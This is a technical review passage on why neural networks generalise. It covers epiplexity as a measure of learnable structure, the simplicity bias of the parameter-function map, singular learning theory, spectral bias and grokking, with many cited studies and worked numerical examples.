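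To test this, they trained models on eight steps of rule 30, which they treat as easy to compute forward but hard to reverse. The loss for forward prediction reached the theoretical minimum, while the loss for backward prediction stayed measurably above it. They then trained models on a large collection of chess games in two formats. The first listed the moves and then the final position, which can be worked out by applying the moves in order. The second gave the final position first, so the model had to infer how the game had reached it. With enough computation, the position-first format gave both higher entropy and higher epiplexity. At small compute budgets the difference disappeared, probably because both models had learned only surface statistics.

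After further training on two new tasks, the two models were about equally accurate at chess puzzles, but the position-first model was much better at judging which side had the advantage. Its games had been harder to predict, so choosing a format by loss alone would have meant choosing the model that was worse at judging positions. Changing only the order of the same record of games thus produced a more useful model. Finzi and colleagues caution that higher epiplexity doesn't guarantee better performance on a particular task, since the extra structure may be irrelevant to it.

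### Can a model learn more than the process that produced the data?

A model trained to give its data high probability moves, in the ideal case, towards the exact distribution of the source. Even so, a simple source can produce a more complex model, because predicting the data can require inferences that the data's writer never made. Finzi and colleagues illustrate this with a remark about murder mysteries by Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI. A novelist can choose the murderer first and write the clues afterwards, but a model that predicts the murderer's name at the end must have worked it out from the evidence.

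A small version of the experiment used rows of 32 cells and four steps of rule 30, with the first h cells of the starting row hidden. The loss fell to about h bits, the amount of information hidden, but the computation needed to get there grew exponentially with h. This is consistent with a model that tries all 2^h possible settings of the hidden cells and rules out those that contradict the visible output. Measured epiplexity also rose with h.

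A second test used random sequences drawn from eight symbols, with each symbol setting the probabilities of the next. The model received part of the table of probabilities and then a sequence of 512 symbols. To predict well, it had to read the entries it was given and estimate the missing ones from the sequence so far, although the program that generated the data contained no method for estimating them. The model's final loss matched that of the best possible combination of the two skills, and epiplexity was higher when part of the table was missing than when all or none of it was.

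This is consistent with the data processing inequality, because the model has gained a procedure for inference but no new facts about the source. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) distinguishes the two by defining one quantity as the mutual information between an agent's internal state and its environment, and another as the description-length form of epiplexity.

### What a larger budget changes

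A program that meets a short time limit also meets a longer one, so a larger budget cannot raise the total S_T + H_T. The split between the two parts can shift either way. Suppose the best program at a small budget is 1,000 bits long and leaves 5,000 bits of entropy. A larger budget might allow a program of 3,000 bits that leaves only 2,000, so that what looked like noise becomes structure. Or it might allow a slower program of 200 bits that leaves 5,500. The total would then fall from 6,000 to 5,700 bits, with less structure and more apparent noise. Noguer i Alonso (2026) applies the measure to markets in *Financial Epiplexity* and also finds that epiplexity need not rise with computation. *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (2026) splits the budget into separate limits on the number of parameters and on computation at the time of use.

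Finzi and colleagues saw epiplexity fall with more computation when they trained transformers on rule 54. One transformer predicted the result of many steps directly, and another, the looped model, worked through the intermediate rows. At small budgets the direct model did better, and its epiplexity rose with computation, probably because it was learning how recurring patterns move and collide. Beyond a certain budget the looped model overtook it, and both the total description length and the epiplexity dropped abruptly. The looped model had probably learned the rule itself and was applying it step by step. More computation led to a simpler and better explanation, but only with a suitable architecture and on data that follow an exact short rule.

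They think this case is uncommon. For natural data at realistic compute budgets, they expect more computation to reveal more structure, so models get larger and less of the data looks like noise. In a simplified model based on scaling laws, they calculate that when computation T is scarce, epiplexity grows as T^0.19 and the entropy above the irreducible minimum shrinks as T^−0.07. Ten times the computation then increases epiplexity by about 55% and reduces the excess entropy by about 15%. On this account, a language model with more computation usually explains its data better by becoming more complex. A much simpler explanation might exist, such as a simulation of the physical world, but finding or running it would take more computation than any practical budget allows.

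### How much structure is guaranteed

More computation can therefore reveal more in the same data, but the theory guarantees very little about how much. Finzi and colleagues prove (Theorem 10) that, if one-way functions exist, some data sources have an epiplexity for efficient programs that grows at least in proportion to log n, where n is the length of the data in bits. For a trillion bits the logarithm is about 40, so the guarantee is 40 bits times an unknown constant. The proof also doesn't identify any such source. It uses a family of pseudorandom functions, each with its own secret key. Any one short program describes only a negligible share of these functions well, and there are so few short programs that, for at least one key, none of them describes the function well. "Short" here means logarithmic in n, because the proof assumes only standard cryptographic security. A stronger assumption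 would give a larger guarantee.

Measurements provide the evidence that human text contains far more structure than this. Finzi and colleagues compared web text, chess games and small images at a budget of 6 × 10^18 arithmetic operations, using models of up to 160 million parameters. Text had the most structure, measured as epiplexity, and images had the least. Over 99% of the information in the images counted as random, and even in text, structure was a tiny part of the total information. They also reanalysed an earlier experiment in which a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on 125 billion tokens. They estimated that an algorithm favouring the data sources on which the loss was falling fastest had produced higher epiplexity. It had also produced better results on other tasks.

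*Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) develops new estimators so that epiplexity can directly guide the choice of training data. *Compositional Objectives* (2026) notes that the original estimators don't naturally supply a per-batch signal that takes little compute and that gradient descent could follow.

For a fixed dataset, the scaling-law model also gives a ceiling. With unlimited computation and D tokens, epiplexity levels off at

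S = (b/(1 − b)) · B · D^(1−b) nats

where B and b are the constants of the data term in the scaling law. With the values that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted, a trillion tokens would yield about 100 billion bits of structure, or a tenth of a bit per token. Ten times as much text would yield about five times as much structure. The figure is rough, because it rests on an estimate from the loss curve that typically comes out several times higher than the more rigorous method. It also assumes that the model sees every token only once, so "unlimited computation" here means an unlimited model size, and the formula puts no limit on what repeated passes might add.

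## Why gradient-based training prefers simple functions

Gradient descent doesn't search through programs or compare their description lengths, and a large network could easily fit its data by memorising them. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis, 2018) cites an experiment in which image classifiers learned random labels almost as quickly as correct ones. Limited capacity therefore can't explain why the same kind of network usually classifies new images well after training on correct labels.

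### How much weight space a function occupies

Many settings of a network's weights produce the same function, and simple functions seem to have far more settings than complex ones. To see why by analogy with computer programs, suppose a machine runs programs of exactly L bits and ignores any bits left over at the end. If the shortest program for a function takes K bits, the other L − K bits can have any values, so at least 2^(L−K) of the 2^L programs compute that function. A program picked at random therefore computes it with a probability of at least 2^−K, even though every program is equally likely to be picked. Similarly, a function that depends on a few precisely set weights leaves the rest of the network's weights free to vary.

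Valle Pérez and colleagues drew random weights up to ten billion times for a network with seven yes-or-no inputs and one yes-or-no output, and recorded which function each draw produced. There are 128 possible input combinations and 2^128, or about 3 × 10^38, possible functions. Some functions came up repeatedly, which almost certainly would not have happened if all functions were equally likely. The probability of the r-th most common function was close to 1/(88.7·r), so the most common one made up about 1% of all draws. Extended to all 2^128 functions, this curve implies that probabilities differ by a factor of up to 10^39, though ten billion draws can confirm only the first ten or so orders of magnitude. The common functions all had low Lempel-Ziv complexity, a computable stand-in for Kolmogorov complexity that roughly counts the distinct fragments in the list of 128 outputs.

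The result fits a general bound from algorithmic information theory:

P(f) ≤ 2^(−a·K(f) + b)

P(f) is the probability that random weights produce the function f, K(f) is its approximate complexity, and a and b are constants that depend on the network but not on f. The bound comes from a codebook that gives likely functions short codewords. A function f gets a codeword of about log₂(1/P(f)) bits. Anyone with a description of the network can work out the codebook, so if that description is short, every likely function has a short description too.

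The bound allows some simple functions to be rare, and a network that produced all functions equally often would also satisfy it. As Valle Pérez and colleagues acknowledge, the argument shows what form a bias would take but doesn't prove that one exists. The evidence that neural networks have such a bias comes from measurement.

### Why a weaker bias is not enough

The number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K, so complex functions could be more likely in total than simple ones even if each complex function were unlikely. If the probability of each function falls as 2^−K, the two effects cancel and every level of complexity has about the same total probability. If it fell only as 2^(−0.8K), functions of complexity 100 would be 2^20, or about a million, times as likely in total as those of complexity zero.

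*Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2023; published in *Nature Communications* in 2025) tested this by varying the strength of the bias. It used the same seven-input problem and a ten-layer network with tanh units, which apply a smooth S-shaped curve. When the initial weights are large, small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer, so random weights produce more complex functions. The network was trained on 64 of the 128 inputs until it got all 64 right. About 2 × 10^19 functions fit those 64 inputs, and a learner that picked one at random would do no better than guessing on the other 64.

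With small initial weights, the total probability was almost equal across levels of complexity, and the trained network predicted simple target functions well. With large initial weights, the network predicted them much less well, although the simplest functions were still about 10^25 times as likely as the average function. It usually settled on a function more complex than the target, while the network with small initial weights usually settled on a simpler one. Both networks performed poorly on very complex targets.

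The size of the initial weights also changes where gradient descent starts, so this comparison alone doesn't show that weight-space volume caused the difference. But the volumes also predicted how complex the trained functions would be. A function that is wrong on a fraction ε of inputs has a probability of about (1 − ε)^m of getting m random training examples right. If it is wrong on a tenth of inputs, its chance of getting 64 random examples right is about one in 850. Mingard and colleagues multiplied this probability by the share of weight space at each level of complexity, and the product closely matched the complexity of the functions that training found.

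### Does training find what random sampling would find?

If volume is the main cause, training should find each function about as often as randomly sampling weights and keeping only those that fit the data. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues tested this in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020), using networks that classified handwritten digits as odd or even. They trained a million networks on the same 10,000 images with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the ordinary batch-by-batch method, and recorded how each network labelled 100 new images, which can be labelled in about 10^30 ways. Sampling weights directly would have taken far too long, so for comparison they drew a million labellings from a Gaussian process, a mathematical model that exactly matches random networks with infinitely wide layers.

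The two methods had 913 labellings in common, which made up 97.7% of SGD's output and 99.96% of the sampler's. The average error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for the sampler. Mingard and colleagues conclude that the main inductive bias exists before training starts, and that the choice of optimiser has a smaller effect.

The agreement is less surprising than the figure of 10^30 makes it seem, because both methods get about 98 of the 100 images right and so differ mostly on a few hard ones. But two accurate methods don't always agree this well. The same study included the neural tangent kernel, an idealised form of gradient descent with infinitely wide layers and infinitely small steps. Its average error was 1.69%, yet the labellings it found covered only 65.8% of what SGD produced. The random sampler therefore matched SGD more closely than this idealised form of gradient descent did.

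These are small classification tasks. Mingard and colleagues cite Wenzel and others, who found larger differences between trained and sampled networks when the sampled networks had finite width. The volume argument also depends on training fitting the data. On the seven-input problem, Valle Pérez and colleagues had to use variants of SGD because plain SGD never got all the training examples right.

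### Singular learning theory

Singular learning theory, which the statistician Sumio Watanabe developed, describes the volume around a single solution more precisely. Let V(ε) be the volume of weights near a solution whose loss is within ε of the minimum. As ε shrinks,

V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ

apart from a possible logarithmic factor. The exponent λ is the learning coefficient. If the loss near the minimum is w₁² + w₂², the allowed region is a disc of area π·ε, so λ = 1. If the loss is w₁² and the second weight has no effect, the region is a strip whose width shrinks as √ε, so λ = 1/2. In general, d weights that each matter independently give λ = d/2, which makes 2λ an effective parameter count. It need not be a whole number, and it can be far below the number of weights. The learning coefficient also has a meaning in bits: halving the tolerance ε shrinks the volume by a factor of 2^λ, so stating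 the weights that much more precisely takes λ more bits.

A neural network's weights can change in many directions without changing the function it computes. AXRP's *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet* (2024), a podcast interview with a mathematician, gives the example of a ReLU, a unit that outputs its input if positive and zero otherwise. Scaling up the weights into such a unit and scaling down the weights out of it by the same factor leaves the network's behaviour unchanged. Murfet considers this symmetry a boring technicality on its own, but he is interested in how different regions of weight space can have different symmetries, which reflect different ways of modelling the data.

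For a Bayesian learner, which spreads its belief over all weights and updates on the data, each region has a cost of approximately

n·L + λ·ln n

where n is the number of examples and L is the region's average loss on them. The learner concentrates on the region with the lowest cost. Suppose solution A has a loss 0.01 nats higher than solution B, but a learning coefficient lower by 50. With 10,000 examples, A pays 100 nats for its worse fit and saves about 460 on the second term, so it wins. With 100,000 examples it pays 1,000 and saves about 576, so B wins. The simplicity bias therefore depends on the amount of data, and enough data can justify a more complex solution.

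Watanabe proved results of this kind for Bayesian learning as the number of independent examples grows without limit. Researchers such as Jesse Hoogland, interviewed in AXRP's *Jesse Hoogland on Singular Learning Theory* (2024), are tracking networks during training to test how far these results carry over to gradient descent.

A low learning coefficient doesn't guarantee a simple function in Kolmogorov's sense. One could build a network that outputs a fixed, very complicated function plus a term that is zero across most of weight space, and the complicated function would have the lowest learning coefficient. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) argues that two networks can perform equally well on their training data but generalise differently, because they compute the answers in essentially different ways.

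### Coarse patterns before fine ones

Gradient descent also learns some patterns much faster than others. When a model's output depends linearly on its weights and it is trained on squared error, the error splits into independent patterns. Each one shrinks exactly in proportion to e^(−r·t), where t is training time and r is a rate that depends on the model and the inputs. If one pattern has a rate of 1 and another a rate of 0.01, the second takes a hundred times as long to learn equally well. At t = 5, less than 1% of the first pattern is left to learn, compared with 95% of the second.

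Patterns that vary slowly across the inputs usually have high rates, because one change to the weights corrects many predictions. Rahaman and colleagues found in 2019 that networks fit the slowly varying parts of a function before the rapidly varying ones, and called this effect spectral bias. The linear calculation only approximates a real network, whose rates change as it learns.

The simplicity bias that comes from the order of learning weakens as training continues. In a short run, a network learns mostly coarse patterns. In a longer run on the same data, it also learns fine ones, which include both real detail and accidents of the sample. The preference that volume in weight space creates among functions that fit equally well doesn't depend on how long training lasts. If a network's good predictions come mainly from the order of learning, more passes over a fixed dataset will eventually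 make them worse unless regularisation limits how much accidental detail it learns.

### Is deep learning a cheap form of Solomonoff induction?

In a 2023 talk, Ilya Sutskever presented gradient descent on a large network as a practical search over programs. The ideal search would find Kolmogorov's shortest program, which no computer can do in general. *Proof idea*, a forum post of February 2025, breaks a similar claim into steps. A transformer that repeatedly reads its own output can imitate a general-purpose computer with limited time and memory, and some of its weights can store the program. Shorter programs leave more weights free to take any value, so uniformly random weights would favour short programs, just as random bits do. Bayesian learning on the network would then be a bounded form of Solomonoff induction, which gradient descent would approximate with less computation.

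A later post, *From SLT to AIT*, derives an error bound for the Bayesian part. Take any setting of the weights as a reference predictor, and let v be the fraction of weight space whose predictions match the reference to within ε bits on every possible input. Then, over n examples,

learner's total loss ≤ reference's total loss + log₂(1/v) + n·ε

The proof is the same as for Solomonoff's method, with v in place of the starting weight. For example, if v is 2^−1,000 and ε is 0.001 bits, the learner loses at most 2,000 bits more than the reference over a million examples. The bound holds even when the examples come from different or changing sources, so it also covers inputs unlike the training data. But the bound is useful only if good predictors occupy a large enough share of weight space, which the proof doesn't show.

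To call this Solomonoff induction, one would also need to show that functions with short programs occupy a large share of weight space. *From SLT to AIT* leaves this as a conjecture and describes it as probably false for arbitrary architectures. A family of polynomials, for instance, has adjustable weights but can't imitate a general-purpose computer. Transformers that write out intermediate steps can, but proving the conjecture even for them turned out to be harder than expected.

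A commenter on *Proof idea* who works on singular learning theory objected that the learning coefficient is not program length. Both sides eventually roughly agreed that a short program implies a low learning coefficient, because unused program bits leave weights free, but that the coefficient may be lower still if the network can predict without imitating a computer.

The step from Bayesian learning to gradient descent is weaker. *Proof idea* acknowledges that Bayesian learning can do some things that SGD can't, such as learning parity. Suppose each input has 50 bits and the label is 1 if an odd number of bits in some hidden subset are 1. The rule takes about 50 bits to state. Each example rules out about half of the 2^50 possible subsets, so 60 examples almost always leave only the right one, and ordinary linear algebra finds it immediately. But every wrong subset predicts the labels no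 better than a coin flip, so getting some of the hidden bits right doesn't make a guess more accurate. Theorists have proved that, for nearly all subsets, the gradient is almost the same whichever one is correct, so gradient descent gets almost no information about the rule, however simple it is.

Training may be unable to reach the simplest explanation, and this matters more for the claim than the details of the bound. In the sampling experiments, networks trained on easy tasks learn roughly the same functions that random sampling would find, but on parity the two differ completely. Nobody knows where language modelling lies between these cases, and no one can sample the weights of a large language model at random to find out. Mingard and colleagues also noticed that their measured bias resembles Solomonoff's weighting, but they leave open whether the connection is superficial or deep.

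### Simple for which network and which optimiser?

The bias comes from the map between weights and functions, so changing the network changes what counts as simple. Mingard and colleagues weakened the bias of a tanh network by enlarging its initial weights, but the same change had almost no effect on a ReLU network. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney and colleagues (2025) used a search procedure to design new activation functions, the curves that units apply to their inputs, for particular tasks. The best curves for images were nearly identical to the standard ones, but curves that favoured more complex functions did better on tabular data, regression and some small algorithmic tasks.

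The choice of optimiser also affects how simple the learned function is. Adam, for years the standard optimiser for language models, gives each weight its own step size based on its recent gradients. In *The Rich and the Simple*, Vasudeva and colleagues (2025) compared Adam with plain gradient descent on a two-class problem where the best boundary between the classes is curved. They proved for a small ReLU network that gradient descent learns a straight boundary, while Adam learns more varied features and a curved boundary closer to the best one. But in the digit experiments of Mingard and colleagues, changing the optimiser changed the results only slightly. The two findings are compatible because an optimiser's bias has little effect when the simplest workable rule is also a good one.

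### When the simplest rule is the wrong one

Shah and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, built images in which a handwritten digit sat above a photograph of a vehicle, and either half was enough to determine the label. The networks learned only from the digit. Shuffling the digits among the test images reduced accuracy to chance, while shuffling the vehicles left it unchanged. In other tests, networks relied on the simpler feature even when it predicted the label less well than the complex one. Ensembles didn't reliably help, because their members tended to learn the same feature.

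A shortcut is a feature that predicts the training labels but fails elsewhere. For example, a classifier may recognise water birds by the water behind them. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) uses description length to predict when a network will rely on a shortcut. Stating a rule takes a fixed number of bits, while the bits needed to make up for its imperfect predictions grow with the number of examples, so the rule with the shortest total description can change as examples are added.

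Suppose a shortcut takes 100 bits to state and wastes 0.3 bits per example, while the robust rule takes 1,000 bits and wastes 0.05. A third rule takes 11,000 bits and wastes none, because it also uses patterns specific to the place each picture came from. The total number of bits is lowest for the shortcut up to 3,600 examples, for the robust rule from there to 200,000, and for the third rule beyond that. More data therefore favours the robust rule at first but can later favour the third rule, which may fail on pictures from a new place.

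Marty and colleagues tested this by training networks to sort handwritten digits into low and high. The digit's colour was an easy but unreliable clue. In other runs, a small watermark was reliable, but using it meant memorising many patterns. To estimate how much information it takes to state each rule, they trained networks on data where only one clue was informative and added up the excess loss until the networks had learned the rule. They then trained new networks on datasets of different sizes with the clues together, and shuffled one clue at a time to see which the network was using. The dataset sizes at which networks switched clues had a correlation of 0.976 with the predicted sizes.

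The experiment measured each clue's complexity using the same kind of network, so it shows that the speed at which a network learns each clue alone predicts which clue it will use when several are available. It doesn't show that training favors short programs in any absolute sense. The networks also switched gradually, whereas the theory predicts a sudden change, and Marty and colleagues caution that real tasks have many overlapping clues, each only partly predictive.

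A rule is worth learning only if it saves more bits across the distinct examples in a dataset than it takes to state. In a billion tokens of text, a rule that takes 10,000 bits to state must save more than 0.00001 bits per token on average. Further passes over a fixed dataset don't add distinct examples, so more computation can help a network find such a rule but can't make a rule worthwhile if it saves less than that. The same rule may be worthwhile for a different learner, because the number of bits needed to state it depends on what the learner starts with. Marty and colleagues suggest that this is one reason pretraining helps, since a network that has already learned related structure needs fewer examples before the more complex rule gives the shorter total description.

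## Small tasks: improvement after the training data are memorised

Once a network predicts every training example correctly and with near certainty, the training loss and its gradient are close to zero. But many settings of a large network's weights fit the data perfectly. If the network has D weights and must fit n numbers, these settings typically form a surface with D − n dimensions. Some points on this surface predict new examples well and others don't, so more computation can still help if something other than the training loss moves the weights along it.

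### What moves the weights after a perfect fit

Weight decay is one such force, since it shrinks the weights at every step whatever the loss. Suppose a model has two weights, u and v, its output is their product, and its only training example requires an output of 4. The settings (1, 4) and (2, 2) both fit, but u² + v² is 17 at (1, 4) and only 8 at (2, 2), so weight decay slowly moves the weights along the curve of perfect fits towards (2, 2).

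Noise in the gradients can have the same effect. In the example, the curve of perfect fits is the floor of a valley in the loss, and the valley is narrower at (1, 4) than at (2, 2). Noise repeatedly moves the weights slightly up the valley's walls. The gradient then pushes them back down, but also slightly towards the wider part of the valley. The weights' typical distance from the floor is proportional to √η, where η is the learning rate. The slope along the valley is proportional to the square of that distance, and therefore to η. Each step is η times the slope, so the weights drift by about η² per step and need on the order of 1/η² steps to move a substantial distance, which is about a million steps for a learning rate of 0.001.

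In *What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?*, Li, Wang and Arora (2021) rigorously analysed this drift for very small learning rates and applied their analysis to a linear prediction problem with d inputs, of which only κ matter. Gradient descent without noise, started from very large weights, needs a number of examples proportional to d. With d = 10,000 and 1,000 examples, it keeps at least 90% of its original squared error on average, however many steps it takes. With noise, the drift favours solutions that use few inputs, so a number of examples proportional to κ·ln d is enough. For κ = 10 that product is about 92, though the theorem doesn't specify the constant of proportionality.

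In this case, more steps on the same data provably lead to a simpler and better solution. However, the noise has to come from random errors that the training program adds to the labels at every step. Random batches don't supply it here, because once the squared error is zero on every example, every batch has a gradient of zero.

### Grokking

*Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022) reported a much more conspicuous late improvement in experiments at OpenAI. The researchers trained small transformers, with about 400,000 parameters, to fill in missing entries in arithmetic tables. One table was for division modulo 97, where numbers wrap around after 96 as hours do on a clock. Each number was an abstract symbol, so the network could learn about it only from the equations it appeared in.

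The training set held half of the 9,312 possible divisions. Accuracy on these was almost perfect within 1,000 steps. On the other half, accuracy barely improved until step 100,000 and became nearly perfect only close to step 1,000,000. A million steps is about 110,000 epochs at the batch size used in most of the experiments. The validation loss rose from about step 100 to step 100,000 before it fell, so a run stopped at step 10,000 would have looked like ordinary overfitting. Power and colleagues called the late jump in accuracy grokking.

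The delay depends strongly on the share of the table used for training. With a large share, training and validation accuracy rise more or less together. For a table that combines permutations of five objects, Power and colleagues found that when the share was between 25% and 30%, each percentage-point reduction raised the median time to generalise by 40–50%. Going from 30% to 25% therefore takes five to eight times as many steps, but the final accuracy is still 100%, so more computation can make up for less data within this range.

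Networks don't improve after memorisation for every rule. When the rule was x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, they only memorised their training data within 100,000 steps, even when given 95% of the table. The formula is short, but the entries were effectively random to these networks, as a pseudorandom generator's output is to any efficient learner. The experiment doesn't show whether the networks would have found the formula with longer training.

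### The mechanism that forms before the jump

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, took apart a one-layer transformer to see what it had learned. They trained it with weight decay on 30% of the 12,769 possible additions modulo 113. The finished network turns each number a into an angle, 2πk·a/113, for a few whole numbers k. It uses the standard trigonometric identities to get the sine and cosine of the sum of two angles, then scores each candidate answer c by

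cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

This is largest when c is the correct answer. With a single k, the best wrong answer scores only 0.0015 less than the right one. But the best wrong answer differs for each k, so the network separates the right answer from the wrong ones by adding up the scores for five values of k. When Nanda and colleagues removed these five frequencies, performance fell to chance. Removing all the others slightly improved performance.

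Because the researchers knew the final mechanism, they could look for it in earlier versions of the network. For the first 1,400 epochs, the network only memorised the training examples. From then until epoch 9,400, the trigonometric mechanism gradually took over on those examples, but the test loss stayed flat and the training loss showed no sign of the change either. Accuracy on new sums jumped between epochs 9,400 and 14,000, as weight decay removed what remained of the memorised answers.

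Researchers can't yet use these measurements to decide whether to keep training. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on networks' internal mechanisms, points out that researchers typically derive such measures from the finished mechanism and then apply them to earlier checkpoints. Nanda and colleagues also had no general method for predicting when a jump would happen.

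### Circuit efficiency and the critical dataset size

*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) proposes a reason why a network that already answers every training question correctly would replace one method with another. It treats the two methods as competing circuits, meaning parts of the network that each compute an answer. A circuit outputs a score, or logit, for every possible answer, and larger gaps between logits mean more confident predictions. Larger logits reduce the training loss even when all the answers are right, while weight decay favours smaller weights. Together they favour the more efficient circuit, meaning the one that produces larger logits from smaller weights. If the general circuit is more efficient but slower to learn, the network memorises first and generalises later.

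Memorisation becomes less efficient with each additional example, while a general rule already covers it. Varma and colleagues confirmed this by training some networks on random labels, which they could only memorise, and others on enough data that they used almost only the general rule. As the dataset grew, the memorising networks needed larger weights to reach a given logit, and the others didn't. There should therefore be a critical dataset size below which memorisation is more efficient than the general rule and the later improvement doesn't happen.

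Varma and colleagues tested a surprising prediction of the theory. They trained a network on the full addition table until it was perfect, then continued training it on a small part of the table. When that part was below a certain size, accuracy on the remaining sums fell to nearly zero. The strength of weight decay did not affect the final accuracy, as the theory also predicted. So with too little data, more computation made the network lose a general rule it had already found.

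They also trained 200 networks from scratch on datasets of 1,500 to 2,050 sums, slightly above their estimate of the critical size. At least six finished training with only a partial late improvement in accuracy. Many others stayed at middling accuracy for millions of epochs before generalising fully.

The critical size depends on the training method and is not the minimum amount of data that determines the rule. Storing one answer modulo 113 takes log₂ 113, or 6.8 bits. Specifying which symbol stands for which number takes at most about 612 bits, and the rule for addition takes perhaps another hundred. A learner that minimised description length would therefore select the rule after a little over a hundred examples, roughly a tenth of what these networks needed. Minimising weight norm and minimising description length both favour simplicity, but they can lead to different solutions for the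 same data.

This account relies on weight decay, but the million-step run by Power and colleagues used none. Varma and colleagues acknowledge that their explanation is incomplete. They suspect that gradient descent also favours efficient circuits, though less strongly than weight decay does, which would also explain why grokking takes longer as weight decay gets weaker.

### Does the network become simpler?

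In *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking*, DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues (2024) measured the description length of a network during training. At each stage, they looked for the crudest version of the weights that kept the training loss within a fixed tolerance, by rounding the weights and replacing the weight matrices with simpler ones. They then compressed the result with bzip2, a file-compression program. The size of the compressed file is an upper bound on the complexity of the simplified network. Without the simplification, the compressed size barely changes during training, because most of the file is random detail.

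On four arithmetic tasks modulo 113, the network's complexity rose while it memorised and fell as it generalised. Networks without regularisation stayed complex and never generalised. In these tasks, better prediction came with a simpler explanation rather than a longer list of special cases.

The result depends on good compression. When DeMoss and colleagues only rounded the weights, they could not see the rise and fall for addition and subtraction in networks trained with weight decay alone. Even their best compressed files were too large for the standard compression theorems to guarantee anything about accuracy on new data.

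### When rounding errors stop the process

Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, found that some networks fail to generalise because of the computer's limited numerical precision. Once a network answers all the training questions correctly, scaling up its logits lowers the loss without changing any answer. The gradient then points largely in this direction, so the logits keep growing. To turn them into probabilities, the program adds up their exponentials. A standard 32-bit floating-point number has only 24 significant binary digits, so if the correct answer's logit is about 17 higher than a wrong answer's, the wrong answer's exponential is too small to change the sum. When this happens for all the wrong answers, the program computes a loss of exactly zero, and the gradient that would strengthen the correct answer disappears.

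Prieto and colleagues trained a network without weight decay on 40% of the additions modulo 113, and its accuracy on the rest stayed at chance. When they replaced the softmax's exponential with a function that grows much more slowly, the same network generalised. In another experiment, they removed the part of each gradient that only rescales the weights, and a transformer reached 100% test accuracy on subtraction within 400 steps, with no initial period of overfitting.

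The weights grew during generalisation in the first of these experiments, so a shrinking weight norm isn't necessary for grokking. General circuits could still be more efficient. For some types of network, gradient descent without weight decay provably increases the gap between right and wrong logits relative to the size of the weights, which is close to what Varma and colleagues mean by efficiency. Rounding errors stop this process early.

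The problem can arise even with weight decay. *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy* (2026) reports that on addition modulo 31, the standard loss stalled in a 16-bit number format and repeatedly spiked in 32-bit. With a corrected formula, test accuracy reached 100% in 16, 32 and 64 bits. A run may therefore stop improving because of rounding error rather than the data.

Much of the delay in grokking also depends on the set-up. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) induced grokking on images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on arithmetic. In *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023) observed it without a neural network, in linear regression and Gaussian processes, and produced it on arithmetic tasks by adding irrelevant inputs. They suggest that it may occur in any model where both error and complexity guide the search. A long delay is therefore a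 poor measure of how deep the hidden rule is, since a better method may find the same rule almost at once.

### Sparse parity and the cost of search

Some rules take a lot of computation to find. In sparse parity, an easier version of the parity problem, the label depends on whether a hidden subset of k of the n input bits contains an odd or even number of ones. For n = 50 and k = 3 there are 19,600 possible subsets, so stating the right one takes about 14 bits, and 20 examples are usually enough to identify it. For k = 6 there are about 15.9 million subsets, but stating the right one still takes only 24 bits.

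In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) trained many kinds of network on problems with up to 30 input bits (n) and four relevant ones (k). All of them could learn the rule, but the number of steps grew roughly as a power of n, with an exponent proportional to k. Theory suggests that gradient descent can't do much better, because any method that learns only from slightly noisy averages over the examples needs on the order of n^k queries. At that rate, doubling n multiplies the work by 8 for k = 3 and by 64 for k = 6, but lengthens the rule by only about three and six bits respectively.

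Accuracy stays close to chance for most of this time, but Barak and colleagues show that gradient descent slowly strengthens the weights on the relevant bits long before accuracy improves. The network isn't guessing at random, since random guessing would sometimes succeed early and they saw no early success in a million runs. For a simplified network trained in infinitely small steps, they prove that the error stays at 49% or more for nearly all of the time before the network solves the task.

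The main experiments used new random examples at every step, so a shortage of data did not cause the long plateau. Barak and colleagues also observed grokking with small fixed samples. In both cases, a model can make steady progress towards a rule while its curve stays flat. But the number of steps needed grows so steeply that gradient descent can fail to find a rule of a few dozen bits on any realistic budget, even when the data are sufficient to identify it.

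### Grokking in language-model pretraining

*Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (2025) looks for delayed generalisation in OLMoE, an openly released language model. It measures memorisation by the model's loss on text from its training data, and generalisation by the model's performance on mathematics, code, commonsense and specialist questions after further training to follow instructions. The analysis concentrates on test questions that the model consistently answers correctly before pretraining ends. This design can show that a skill appears some time after the model has memorised training text. It doesn't test whether validation loss can fall again after a long rise, and because it selects questions that the model eventually gets right, it largely leaves out skills that more training would never produce.

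Web text probably behaves differently from an arithmetic table. A rule of a few hundred bits determines every entry in the addition table, including those left out of training, but no such rule determines the next token of a text. To predict well, a language model must store many isolated facts, so removing everything it has memorised would make its predictions worse. The training set in the arithmetic experiments also contained 30% of all possible questions, and no collection of text can contain close to that share of all possible texts.

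Varma and colleagues add that their explanation of the sudden jump requires two well-separated groups of circuits, one quick to learn but inefficient and the other slow to learn but efficient. Language modelling needs many skills, such as spelling, grammar and arithmetic, and they expect the circuits for these to vary widely in learning speed and efficiency. Many small improvements at different times would then add up to gradual improvement overall.

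That could hide grokking of individual skills. Suppose a model acquires 10,000 skills, each in a sudden jump that lowers the average loss by 0.0001 nats. If the jumps are spread over the whole run, the loss falls by one nat in total, and its curve looks smooth. Detecting the jumps would require separate tests for individual skills. But this picture also gives no reason to expect a language model whose validation loss has been rising for many epochs to recover suddenly, as the network trained on division did.

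## Controlled tests of which inductive biases find the law behind the data

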